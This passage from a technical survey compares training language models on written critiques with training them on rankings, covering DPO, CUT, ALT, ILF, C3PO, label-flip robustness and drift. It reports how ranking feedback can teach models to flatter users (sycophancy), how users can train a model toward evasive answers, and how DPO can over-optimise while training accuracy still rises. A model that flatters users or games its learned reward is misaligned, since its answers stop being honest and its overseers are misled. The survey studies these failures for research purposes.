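Xu and colleagues compared critiques with ratings more directly. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, with ratings and critiques from GPT-4. They applied DPO to every pair of responses with different ratings, up to six pairs per prompt, and CUT to the same responses with their critiques. With 1,000 prompts, CUT scored 37.5 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval for one Llama 2 model and 23.0 points higher for the other. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests. These tests measure how a model ranks the available answers, which Xu and colleagues suspect favours training on rankings.

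The critiques had an advantage because Xu and colleagues tried to improve them but not the ratings. UltraFeedback's own critiques mostly praise the responses, and CUT did poorly with them, so the researchers wrote new instructions and had GPT-4 produce new critiques. They acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult because the two kinds of data differ in format and perhaps in quality.

The difference in loss functions is an even bigger problem for the comparison. Unlike DPO, CUT trains the model to imitate satisfactory responses, and an unaligned model can gain a lot from imitation. When Xu and colleagues trained the plain Llama 2 on the same 1,317 critiques by different methods, its scores differed by up to 58 points, more than the 37.5-point gap they attribute to critiques being better than ratings.

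They also trained on 10,827 critiques of summaries and used ROUGE-L to measure how much the model's summaries overlapped with reference summaries. The plain Llama 2 scored 10.2 with DPO on revisions, 25.4 with SFT on revisions, 38.5 with critique prediction and 39.8 with CUT. Critique prediction had badly damaged the chat model's general responses, but here it came close to the best method. One likely reason is that the summary data included satisfactory responses, while the general data had none. The result of testing critiques with only one loss may therefore depend more on how well that loss suits the data than on the critiques themselves.

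Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast in mathematics. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved an average of 27.0% of problems across five benchmarks. Conditional training on critiques raised the average to 28.8%. With the same kind of brief feedback, critique fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the critiques, lowered the average to 9.1%. Song and colleagues compared methods that learn from revisions, and report that imitating only the correct revisions worked less well than weighting revisions by how much they improved on the model's first attempts.

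### The same judgement in words and numbers

One way to test whether words help is to train one model on a judgement expressed in words and another on the same judgement expressed as a number. The best-known results for ALT come from this kind of experiment, although their main comparison is with PPO. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT matched PPO on summarisation with about 20% of the training samples. GPT-4 rated ALT's summaries better than PPO's in 50% of 1,000 cases, and ALT's summaries were shorter, averaging 46 tokens compared with 68.

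The 20% figure refers only to prompts. ALT used about 19,000 and PPO used 116,000. In each of ten rounds, ALT generated 96 summaries for each of 2,048 prompts, so a reward model had to score almost 2 million summaries. ALT trained on about 200,000 of them. It needed fewer Reddit posts than PPO, but it did not obviously need less feedback or computation.

A reward model trained on human comparisons scored the summaries, and a rule turned each score into "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" or "Horrible", so no person wrote feedback on them. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from comparisons after a program has put them into words.

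A comparison with Quark, an earlier method, is more informative. Like ALT, Quark sorts responses into five bands by score and trains the model to write a response for a given band, but it labels each band with a new token instead of a word. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used the same reward model and number of summaries for their version of Quark as for ALT. Quark beat PPO 36% of the time, while ALT beat it 50% of the time. Both methods' labels contain the same information, so the difference can't come from extra information per example. The model had already learned what "Excellent" meant in its original training, but it had to learn the meaning of each new token from scratch.

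The toxicity results fit this explanation. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and Google's Perspective API scored the most toxic one. The average was 0.148 for Quark and 0.082 for ALT. The comparison with PPO is less reliable because PPO's score of 0.218 came from earlier research that used an older version of the API. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues measured Quark again, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 0.165, and ALT's advantage would shrink from 62% to about 50%.

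In dialogue, ALT produced fewer harmful responses than a publicly available DPO model and was almost as helpful. But GPT-3.5 both labelled ALT's training responses and judged the results, so only ALT had been trained on the judge's labels. When GPT-3.5 instead wrote unrestricted critiques of summaries, the resulting model beat PPO only 33% of the time.

Luo and colleagues used real critiques and took more care to match the two signals. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each response and then scored the response. The feedback-conditional policy was trained on the critiques, and GRPO used the scores. The table shows average accuracy. The baseline for training without new responses is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on correct responses.

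| Training | Feedback used | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| SFT on correct responses | Correctness | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Conditional training | Critiques | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | Scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| SFT on correct responses, then GRPO | Correctness and scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Conditional training, then rounds of new responses | Critiques | 38.7% | 47.8% |

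Critiques did slightly worse than correctness labels on a fixed set of responses, and slightly better than scores once the model generated new ones. Two of the five mathematics benchmarks are 30-problem competitions, and solving one more of those problems in every run would raise the average by 0.7 points, more than critiques' final lead of 0.3 points. Changing the batch size also had a larger effect than that lead, raising the critique-trained model's average from 35.3% to 38.7%.

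The critique-trained model also had some help from correctness and scores. Luo and colleagues used only prompts that produced both correct and incorrect responses, and trained on one of each. They also used the scores to decide which critiques counted as praise. The result still shows that a model can learn about as much from words as from scores, but it gives little reason to think that the model learned more from words, at least on problems where a single correctness score already contains most of the relevant information.

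### Whether better critiques teach more

More informative critiques seem to help when the loss stays the same. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write critiques in the style of either a casual user or a professional reviewer. A typical casual critique says that the answer looks right and is easy to follow, while a professional one comments separately on correctness, clarity and reasoning. In mathematics, the trained model scored 32.8% with casual critiques and 35.3% with professional ones.

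Xu and colleagues also tested CUT with two sets of critiques, both written by GPT-4 about the same responses and used with the same loss. CUT did better on all five benchmarks with the critiques that pointed out faults than with the original, mostly positive ones.

These experiments make it plausible that critiques help partly because of the information they contain. They don't show how many comparisons would teach a model as much as one good critique, because each experiment compared critiques with less useful text, not with rankings. CUT could also hardly use the alternative text, since it relies on complaints to decide which words to penalise.

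### One loss for critiques, revisions and comparisons

In 2025, Yu, Lin and colleagues, in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, trained one model with the same loss on several kinds of feedback. They started with Vicuna-7B and 30,000 prompts, divided equally between summarisation, dialogue and question answering. GPT-3.5 supplied the feedback in three forms:

- **Critique:** GPT-3.5 suggested improvements to Vicuna's response, and Vicuna revised it.
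- **Revision:** GPT-3.5 rewrote the response itself.
- **Comparison:** GPT-3.5 chose the better of two responses from Vicuna.

Each form of feedback produced a pair of responses for DPO, and in the first two cases the revision was the preferred response. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' responses to 3,000 new prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Feedback used for DPO | Summarisation | Dialogue | Question answering | Average |
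|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| Critique | 3.67 | 3.54 | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Revision | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.95 | 3.60 |
| Comparison | 4.11 | 3.52 | 3.70 | 3.78 |

Comparisons had the best average, but only because they did better on summarisation. Critiques did better than comparisons on question answering and about as well on dialogue. When Yu and colleagues used the same pairs to train a reward model for PPO, comparisons did best on all three tasks, averaging 3.83, against 3.62 for revisions and 3.58 for critiques.

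The critique and comparison rows are the fairest to compare, because Vicuna wrote all the responses and GPT-3.5 gave all the feedback. In the revision row, GPT-3.5, the stronger model, wrote the preferred responses. This may have helped with question answering, where GPT-3.5 could add facts that Vicuna didn't know, but its revisions did worse than Vicuna's own on the other two tasks.

Even the fairest comparison puts critiques at a disadvantage. GPT-3.5 picked the winner of each comparison, but Yu and colleagues assumed that Vicuna's revisions were better than its original responses. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 often revises badly, so some of these pairs probably had the wrong winner. DPO also cannot use the text of a critique, so the experiment measures only the part of the critique that Vicuna incorporated into its revision. Using the same loss for both kinds of feedback removes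 one confound, but that loss can still favour one of them.

### Which feedback suits which prompt

Yu and colleagues explain the differences between tasks with a measure of how much each pair can teach. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the better response, as a share of the probability it gives to both. The uncertainty about which response is better is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

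The information gain is this uncertainty for the current model minus the same quantity for an ideal model, so a pair is useful when the uncertainty is high for the current model and low for the ideal one. Suppose Vicuna gives two summaries equal probability, while an ideal model gives the better one 95% of their combined probability. The gain is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits. If Vicuna already gives the better summary 90%, the gain is only $0.47 - 0.29 = 0.18$ bits.

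They estimated the gain on 500 separate prompts, grouped by how uncertain Vicuna was about the words of its own response. Critiques had a slight advantage when uncertainty was low, revisions by GPT-3.5 were best in the middle group, and comparisons were best when uncertainty was high. Their examples suggest that Vicuna can act on a critique of its response to an easy prompt but not to a hard one. Comparisons may be more informative on hard prompts because two attempts can differ a lot in quality, whereas attempts at an easy prompt tend to be alike.

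The DPO results fit this pattern. Critiques worked best for dialogue, where Vicuna was least uncertain, revisions for question answering, where it was more uncertain, and comparisons for summarisation, where it was most uncertain. However, critiques led by only 0.02 in dialogue, and the PPO results don't show the pattern.

Yu and colleagues then divided all 30,000 prompts into three equal groups by uncertainty and collected the recommended kind of feedback for each. DPO on this matched mixture scored 4.16, compared with 3.78 for comparisons alone and 3.69 for a random mixture. DPO on all three kinds of feedback for every prompt scored only 3.59, despite using three times as much data. Six researchers judged 300 examples and preferred the matched mixture's response in 51.4% of cases and the response from comparisons alone in 19.1%. The rest were ties.

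They also tried the other five ways of assigning the three kinds of feedback to the three groups. Average scores from OpenAssist, an open-source reward model, ranged from 0.665 for the worst assignment to 1.010 for the recommended one. Scores for the three kinds used alone ranged only from 0.689 to 0.798. In this experiment, which prompts received critiques mattered more than whether critiques were better on average.

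OpenAssist had also supplied the rewards used to estimate information gain, so its scores were not an independent test of the resulting rule. However, GPT-4 and the human judges both rated the matched mixture best. The rule depends on the model. A model that can revise hard responses would probably gain from critiques on prompts where Vicuna needed comparisons.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Signals | Loss or use | Model | Examples | Judge | Result | Main confound |
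|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Critiques; comparisons | SFT on revisions; reward model picks from 64 | GPT-3 175B; FeedME with OPT-13B | 5,000 of each | People | Comparisons ahead | 64 attempts against one |
| Jin and colleagues | Critiques with human revisions | SFT | Falcon-40B-Instruct | 1,000 | GPT-4 | Revisions beat ChatGPT's originals 56.6% of the time | No model trained on comparisons |
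| Xu and colleagues | Critiques; ratings turned into pairs | CUT; DPO | Two Llama 2 13B models | 1,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | Critiques ahead by 37.5 and 23.0 points | Different losses; new critiques but old ratings |
| Abadal Lloret and colleagues, summarisation | Word labels; scores | Conditional training; PPO | GPT-J 6B | 19,000 prompts; 116,000 prompts | GPT-4 | Even, at 50% | 96 scored summaries per prompt; no written critiques |
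| Abadal Lloret and colleagues, toxicity | Word labels; scores | Conditional training; PPO | GPT-2 Large | 85,000 prompts for ALT | Perspective API | 0.082 for words, 0.218 for scores (lower is better) | Different versions of the judge |
| Luo and colleagues | Critiques; scores | Conditional training; GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B | Problems from a set of 251,000 | Known answers (mathematics) | 38.7% for critiques, 38.4% for scores | Different losses |
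| Yu and colleagues | Critiques; revisions; comparisons | DPO for all | Vicuna-7B | 30,000 of each | GPT-4 | 3.68; 3.60; 3.78 out of 5 | Stronger writer for revisions; unchecked revisions after critiques |

Only Yu and colleagues tested critiques against comparisons using the same loss, and all their feedback came from a model. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have trained the same model with the same loss on people's critiques and on people's comparisons of the same responses. Song and colleagues kept their training method fixed when they replaced critiques with right-or-wrong verdicts, but a verdict on one response isn't a comparison, their method uses reinforcement learning, and a model wrote their critiques. Hübotter and colleagues changed both the feedback and the loss when they compared SDPO with GRPO.

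## How well does each hold up under wrong feedback and new prompts?

Most experiments that compare critiques with rankings treat the feedback as correct. In practice, some of it is wrong, and the trained model will receive prompts that no annotator saw. A comparison can be wrong in only one way, by ranking the worse response higher, so an error pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. A critique can be false, vague or incomplete, and the refiner may ignore it.

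### Flipped labels

Suppose every reader prefers summary B to summary A, but 20% of the labels are flipped because annotators clicked the wrong summary. DPO gives flipped labels extra influence because it takes its largest steps on pairs that the model orders differently from the label. When the model's margin in favour of B, $\beta(u_B - u_A)$, is 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88. With four correct labels for every flipped one, the average push on the margin is −0.08, so training reduces it. The margin settles at $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, where the model predicts that annotators choose B 80% of the time.

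With unlimited data, randomly flipped labels would make the model's rankings less confident without reversing them, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Real datasets usually contain each pair only once, so there are no correct labels for the same pair to offset a flipped one.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that DPO's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. Dr. DPO, the variant the paper proposes, lost nearly as much, falling from 66.2% to 58.8%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive to flips and that three corrected methods were moderately resilient.

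Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived one of these corrections. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of flipped labels and $\mathcal{L}(a, b)$ is the DPO loss for preferring $a$ to $b$, their loss for a recorded preference is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the true labels. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two terms instead of subtracting and doesn't divide by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes towards B when 20% of labels are wrong and the margin is 2.

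| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | +0.45 | −1.21 | +0.12 |

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss with no flips. Conservative DPO reduces the effect of each flipped label, but it also limits the margin between the preferred and rejected responses when the label is right.

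Robust DPO's steps are correct on average but individually larger, which makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, the error is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Keeping this bound fixed takes 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20% as it does with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40%.

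The theory also assumes that the developer knows $\varepsilon$ and that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, but the second assumption is harder to satisfy. In Cai and Li's model of user behaviour, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ flips a share $(1-\eta)/2$ of labels, so a careless user with $\eta = 0.2$ gets 40% wrong and a fully attentive user gets none wrong. A single correction for both is too weak for the careless user and too strong for the attentive one. In experiments on a safety dataset with up to 30% of labels flipped, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that conservative and robust DPO slowed the decline in performance, but performance still fell noticeably at the higher rates.

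### Finding the wrong labels

A developer could instead try to identify the flipped labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show how little one label can reveal. Suppose 75% of annotators would sincerely prefer B. A label in favour of A might be a slip, or it might come from the other 25%. Even a judge who knew the 75% figure, and who thought a flip as likely as not, would misclassify a quarter of the labels. If $d$ is the true difference in score, the lowest possible error rate is

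$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

For the expected rate of mistakes to be only about one in 10,000 labels, every pair would need a score difference of 9.2, at which only one annotator in 10,000 would sincerely choose the other response.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu aim to find only the flipped labels that the model strongly contradicts. Their method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the comparison as it is in DPO, 0.5 removes its influence, and 0 reverses the label. They report that raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% did not lower the win rate, which exceeded that of DPO trained on the unflipped data. One possible reason is that the unflipped data already contained errors.

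The method first fits an ordinary DPO model, treating all the labels as correct, and then searches for labels that contradict that model. It has to start this way because its objective has the same value if every label and every weight is reversed. It would treat a correct label that contradicts a widespread error as flipped.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) tests a similar approach by flipping 20% of the labels. A randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are useful for weighting the data but too inaccurate for deleting individual labels with confidence.

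The error rate in real datasets is uncertain. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says it may exceed 20%. *PLC-DPO* reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of UltraFeedback, but the reward model may have been wrong, and some pairs have no right answer. Annotators who compare the same responses also often disagree.

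### When the errors all point the same way

More data and better losses can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of a bias that annotators share. Suppose annotators give a summary 1 point for accuracy and 1.5 points for being long, and they compare a short, correct summary with a long one that has the wrong date. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the wrong one 62% of the time, and DPO fits the model to that preference. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2 strengthens this error because it treats the 62% as a noisy version of a stronger preference and trains the model as though 70% of annotators preferred the wrong summary.

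Ranking feedback can also reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win comparisons. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user to a correct one. Removing the obviously flattering responses may not be enough, because more recent evidence indicates that DPO can pass on a tendency to agree with users through pairs on unrelated subjects.

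Length also affects models used as judges. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained ALT only on summaries that had not been cut off at the length limit, partly to offset GPT-4's bias toward longer responses in the evaluation. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects its win rates for length.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested biased label noise by flipping the labels of some pairs so that shorter responses appeared better. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could be reversed by a small change in the model, and flipped pairs were overrepresented among these. But the bias was added to an existing dataset, where it conflicted with the other labels. A preference shared by nearly all annotators would not create that conflict.

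Critiques can share a bias too, but a developer can notice it by reading them. Of the critiques that Scheurer and colleagues used for training, 77% concerned coverage, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence. Each critique had to address the most important fault, so omissions may have been the summaries' main problem; the model's summaries averaged 29 tokens, while the annotators' own averaged 41. Still, a model trained on these critiques will mostly learn to include more, and a developer who doesn't want that can see it before training. The developer would need statistical analysis to find the same tendency in the same annotators' comparisons.

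### False, vague and ignored critiques

Suppose an annotator misreads the library notice and writes, "The closing date should be 30 March." In ILF, the refiner may include the false date in only some of its revisions. The selection step favours those revisions because it picks the one that best incorporates the critique, and SFT then trains the model to write the false date. A refiner that follows critiques closely therefore helps ILF when the critiques are true but harms it when they are false. A check against the notice, or unit tests for a program, would reject the wrong revision regardless of the critique.

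Ignored critiques do less damage in imitation methods than in contrastive ones. If the refiner returns summary A unchanged, SFT trains the model on a text it was already likely to write, which slightly reinforces the error and wastes the annotator's effort. With a contrastive loss, pairing the original with a barely changed revision can cause likelihood displacement. In the experiments of Scheurer and colleagues, 43% of the selected revisions failed to fix the main point of the critique.

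Vague critiques weaken the training signal but don't make it false. ILF showed an advantage in 2022 with 100 prescriptive critiques written by Scheurer and colleagues, but the advantage did not recur with 100 critiques from paid annotators. In that second case, models trained on revisions and models trained on uncorrected summaries both beat human-written summaries 19.6% of the time. The researchers' critiques had also raised the revisions' win rate against the original summaries by 10.2 points, from 50.3% to 60.5%, compared with 4.5 points for the paid annotators' critiques.

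Vagueness is a plausible cause, but much else changed between the two experiments. The 2022 experiment tested 100 posts and the researchers judged the results themselves, while the later one used 698 posts and independent judges. The method for selecting revisions also changed. The advantage over uncorrected summaries returned with 5,000 of the varied critiques, which suggests that using more critiques can make up for each being less informative.

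Having more critiques did not help ALT when GPT-3.5 wrote them without restrictions. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that the model's summaries changed a lot during training, yet their average score from a reward model went from 2.89 to 2.82. They suggest that contradictions between critiques of the same summary may be one cause, and that small models may also struggle to process long feedback. Restricting GPT-3.5 to four fixed phrases made it more consistent but removed the detail that was supposed to make text better than a score.

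### Replies from users

Users' replies combine these problems, because nobody asked the users for feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi described such replies as a noisy learning signal. Training on what users said helped on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. How useful the feedback was also depended heavily on the quality of the user's original prompt, since an unclear request may lead to a complaint.

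Kleine Buening and colleagues got better results in 2026 with self-distillation, in which the model's own interpretation of a reply determines how much the model changes. Noise still reduced the benefit, as the model improved less from a random sample of conversations than from the curated ones, which make up about 3% of the full collection.

A clear reply can also train the model badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may encourage misleading or evasive responses, and that their method cannot tell such replies from harmless ones. Anyone who can supply feedback can also use it deliberately to make the model worse. The training can be undone, however. When a simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

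### Feedback applied where it does not belong

Even a correct critique can do harm if the model applies it too widely. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this overgeneralisation with 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which came from GPT-4. These were standing instructions, not critiques of a particular response, and each applied only in some situations. One asked the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. They tested it on three kinds of prompt:

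- **In scope:** a request for a basic queue class in Python, where the instruction applies.
- **Near scope:** a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but needs an answer in words.
- **Out of scope:** a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

Their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), builds its training data from the instruction alone. GPT-4 lists categories of prompt where the instruction could apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing dataset. The model being trained, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answers all of them and then revises its in-scope answers to follow the instruction. Training combines three losses:

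$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

The DPO term trains the model to make each revision more likely relative to the original answer. The SFT terms, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, train it to keep giving its original answers where the instruction doesn't apply.

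Stephan and colleagues scored each response from −1 to 1 based on whether it followed the instruction more closely than the original model's response. For in-scope prompts they averaged the scores, so higher is better. For all other prompts they averaged the absolute values, so lower is better because any change counts against the method. They used simple rules to score responses for 14 instructions and GPT-4 for the rest.

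| Method | Change where the instruction applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Instruction in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| SFT on revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| SFT on revisions and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on revisions against originals | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

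The model followed the instruction most closely when the instruction was in the prompt, but it also changed its answers to many unrelated prompts, despite being told to apply the instruction only where relevant. Asking the model to reason first halved these unwanted changes but also made it follow the instruction much less. C3PO kept most of the compliance and removed most of the unwanted changes.

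The four trained versions used the same revisions, so the table also shows the effect of the loss function. DPO alone spread the change more widely than SFT and followed the instruction less well. Adding the SFT terms improved both scores, which suggests that DPO alone had made the model's responses worse in general. The two columns aren't directly comparable because positive and negative changes can cancel in the first but not in the second.

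Stephan and colleagues derive what DPO aims for with such pairs. If $\pi^-$ is the original model and $\pi^+$ is the model revising under the instruction, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^-(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model leaves emojis out of 20% of its emails, and out of 90% when told to avoid them. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal model also leaves them out of 90%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it leaves them out of 99.7%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never uses them. A small $\beta$ therefore changes the model's behavior more than the instruction does. The formula covers only the prompts in the training data, and nothing in the DPO term limits how far the change spreads to other prompts.

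C3PO can also restrain the model too strongly on irrelevant prompts. Compliance dropped substantially when the researchers trained the model to match the original model's full probabilities at every token on these prompts, instead of imitating its sampled answers. In a small test with ten pairs of instructions, they trained a separate set of weight changes for each instruction and added the two sets together. The combined model followed both instructions about as well as separately trained models followed each one.

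The tests show that models can apply a written instruction with the wrong scope. A comparison doesn't specify a scope at all. If an annotator prefers the code-only answer to a Python question, nothing in the comparison indicates whether the preference extends to questions about history. Stephan and colleagues did not train on such comparisons, so the tests don't show that text is worse than rankings at conveying scope.

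### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implied reward. Training fits it to a limited set of pairs, so its values for all other responses are extrapolations. Changing these values also changes the probabilities of the responses, so an error in the implied reward immediately becomes an error in what the model writes.

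The penalty for leaving the reference model doesn't prevent this either. With a single label per pair, the recorded preference for $y_w$ is unanimous, so perfect optimisation would make the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ infinite for every value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ changes how fast the model moves, but widening the margin always lowers the loss on that pair. In practice, only the end of training and the influence of other pairs limit how far the model moves.

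Rafailov and colleagues confirmed the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). As DPO and similar methods moved models further from the reference model, quality eventually declined much as it does in RLHF, often before training had finished one pass through the data. In the Pythia run by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, ranking accuracy kept rising during such a decline, so a developer who monitors only the training comparisons would miss the decline.

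### Drift after training on revisions

SFT on revisions can change a model a lot, even though it has no reward to over-optimise. Scheurer and colleagues measured how much GPT-3 changed after training on three kinds of summary. The last two columns give the KL divergence in each direction.

| Summaries used for training | Average loss per token before training | Original from trained model | Trained from original model |
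|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, by FeedME | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Revisions (ILF) | 1.37 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Written by people | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The human summaries were the least like what GPT-3 would have written, yet training on them changed GPT-3 the least. This may be because a single model wrote all the revisions, giving them a consistent style that GPT-3 could learn quickly, while 31 annotators wrote the human summaries. The model trained on revisions also predicted new revisions much better than the model trained on human summaries predicted new human summaries, which supports this explanation.

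Scheurer and colleagues measured drift because earlier research had linked it to undesirable behaviour in models optimised on comparisons. They present their figures as a preliminary step. The figures come from texts that the models wrote without a prompt, so they indicate that the training affected more than summaries, but not whether the effect was good or bad. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that ILF's larger drift may partly explain its better win rate. That advantage is uncertain, because ILF's lead over training on human summaries shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6 in a second set of judgements of the same summaries.

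Repeated rounds of ILF gave mixed results. After three rounds of 100 revisions each, a model trained continuously did no better than one trained once on 300 first-round revisions, with a win rate of 50.9%. Training the original GPT-3 on the revisions from all three rounds together gave a win rate of 55.6%. The researchers suspect that continuous training made the model forget what it had learned in earlier rounds. If so, a developer can keep the benefit of new critiques by retraining the base model on all the revisions, though doing this with two rounds gave no gain.

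### New prompts

The survey by Shen and colleagues predicted that supervised methods would generalise less well than reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) and found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs, especially those very different from the training data, but made the model's responses less varied. RLHF normally starts from an SFT model and adds comparisons, so the advantage may come from the extra feedback as well as from the algorithm.

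Supervised methods that collect new responses between rounds seem to do better than plain SFT. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained ALT on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to PPO's 48% of the time, compared with 50% on Reddit posts. With 100 articles, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 2-point drop isn't evidence that ALT did worse against PPO on news. In the toxicity experiment, switching to story prompts from another dataset raised ALT's score by 0.031 and PPO's by 0.016. ALT's score stayed well below PPO's, though the same caveat about the older scoring tool applies.

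Plain imitation can worsen performance on other tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on logged responses, which halved its AlpacaEval 2.0 score. Its accuracy also fell from 81.9% to 73.2% on precise instructions and from 58.1% to 51.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. After self-distillation on the same conversations, its accuracy was 83.2% on precise instructions and 58.0% on MMLU-Pro. Both methods used a fixed set of conversations, so supervised training as such did not cause the damage.

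Shen and colleagues' prediction therefore holds up best when a model imitates a fixed set of responses. The evidence does not support extending it to every supervised method. DPO in particular needs separate tests, because its loss differs from SFT's and its training data usually contain no newly generated responses.

A reward model trained on one group of annotators' comparisons can also be less accurate at predicting another group's choices. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 of their own comparisons of summaries. It predicted 73.4% of new choices by their annotators but only 61.9% of those in an older dataset, which also consisted of summaries of Reddit posts. The same kind of model trained on 90,000 comparisons from the older dataset predicted 69.3% of the choices in that dataset and 68.6% of the newer ones. Despite having 18 times as much training data, it was less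 accurate on the newer choices than the first model.

### Failures, detection and remedies

The remedies below reduce each problem, and none of them removes it completely.

| Failure | Signal affected | How a developer can detect it | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly flipped labels | Rankings | Partly, from labels that the model strongly contradicts; one label per pair is rarely enough | Robust loss, weights for each comparison, or repeated labels |
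| Shared bias towards length or flattery | Both | Hard to see in rankings; easier to read in critiques | Pairs matched for length, and separate checks of accuracy |
| False critique | Text | Check the revision against the source or with tests | Select revisions for correctness as well as compliance |
| Vague or contradictory critiques | Text | Compare several critiques of the same response | Ask for specific corrections, or use fixed labels |
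| Ignored critique | Text | Compare the revision with the original | Generate several revisions and discard those that fix nothing |
| Uninformative user replies | Text | The reply hardly changes the model's probabilities | Filter conversations, or use self-distillation |
| Overgeneralisation | Shown for written instructions; possible for rankings | Test on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts | Train on the original answers to those prompts, as C3PO does |
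| Over-optimisation | Rankings | Win rate of new responses falls while accuracy on the training pairs rises | Stop earlier, or collect comparisons of current responses |
| Drift from the base model | Both | Measure KL divergence and test unrelated skills | Mix in the original model's answers, or retrain from the base model |
| Poor transfer to new prompts | Both | Test on another dataset and with other annotators | Broader prompts, and new responses between rounds |

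## Can critiques and rankings be used together?

Revising a response to address a critique produces ranking feedback, because the original and the revision form a pair in which the revision is ranked higher. If the two texts differ only in the fault the annotator named, a contrastive loss trains the model mainly on that fault.

This works only if the revision is better than the original. In the 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, labelling every selected revision as the winner would have misordered roughly three pairs in ten, according to the human judges. An annotator could catch these pairs by comparing each revision with its original.

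### Training on marked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues tested revision pairs based on passages their annotators had marked. These annotations took only slightly longer to collect than comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote the passages of its own that annotators disliked, working from left to right, which produced 277 chains of revisions containing 1,303 single edits.

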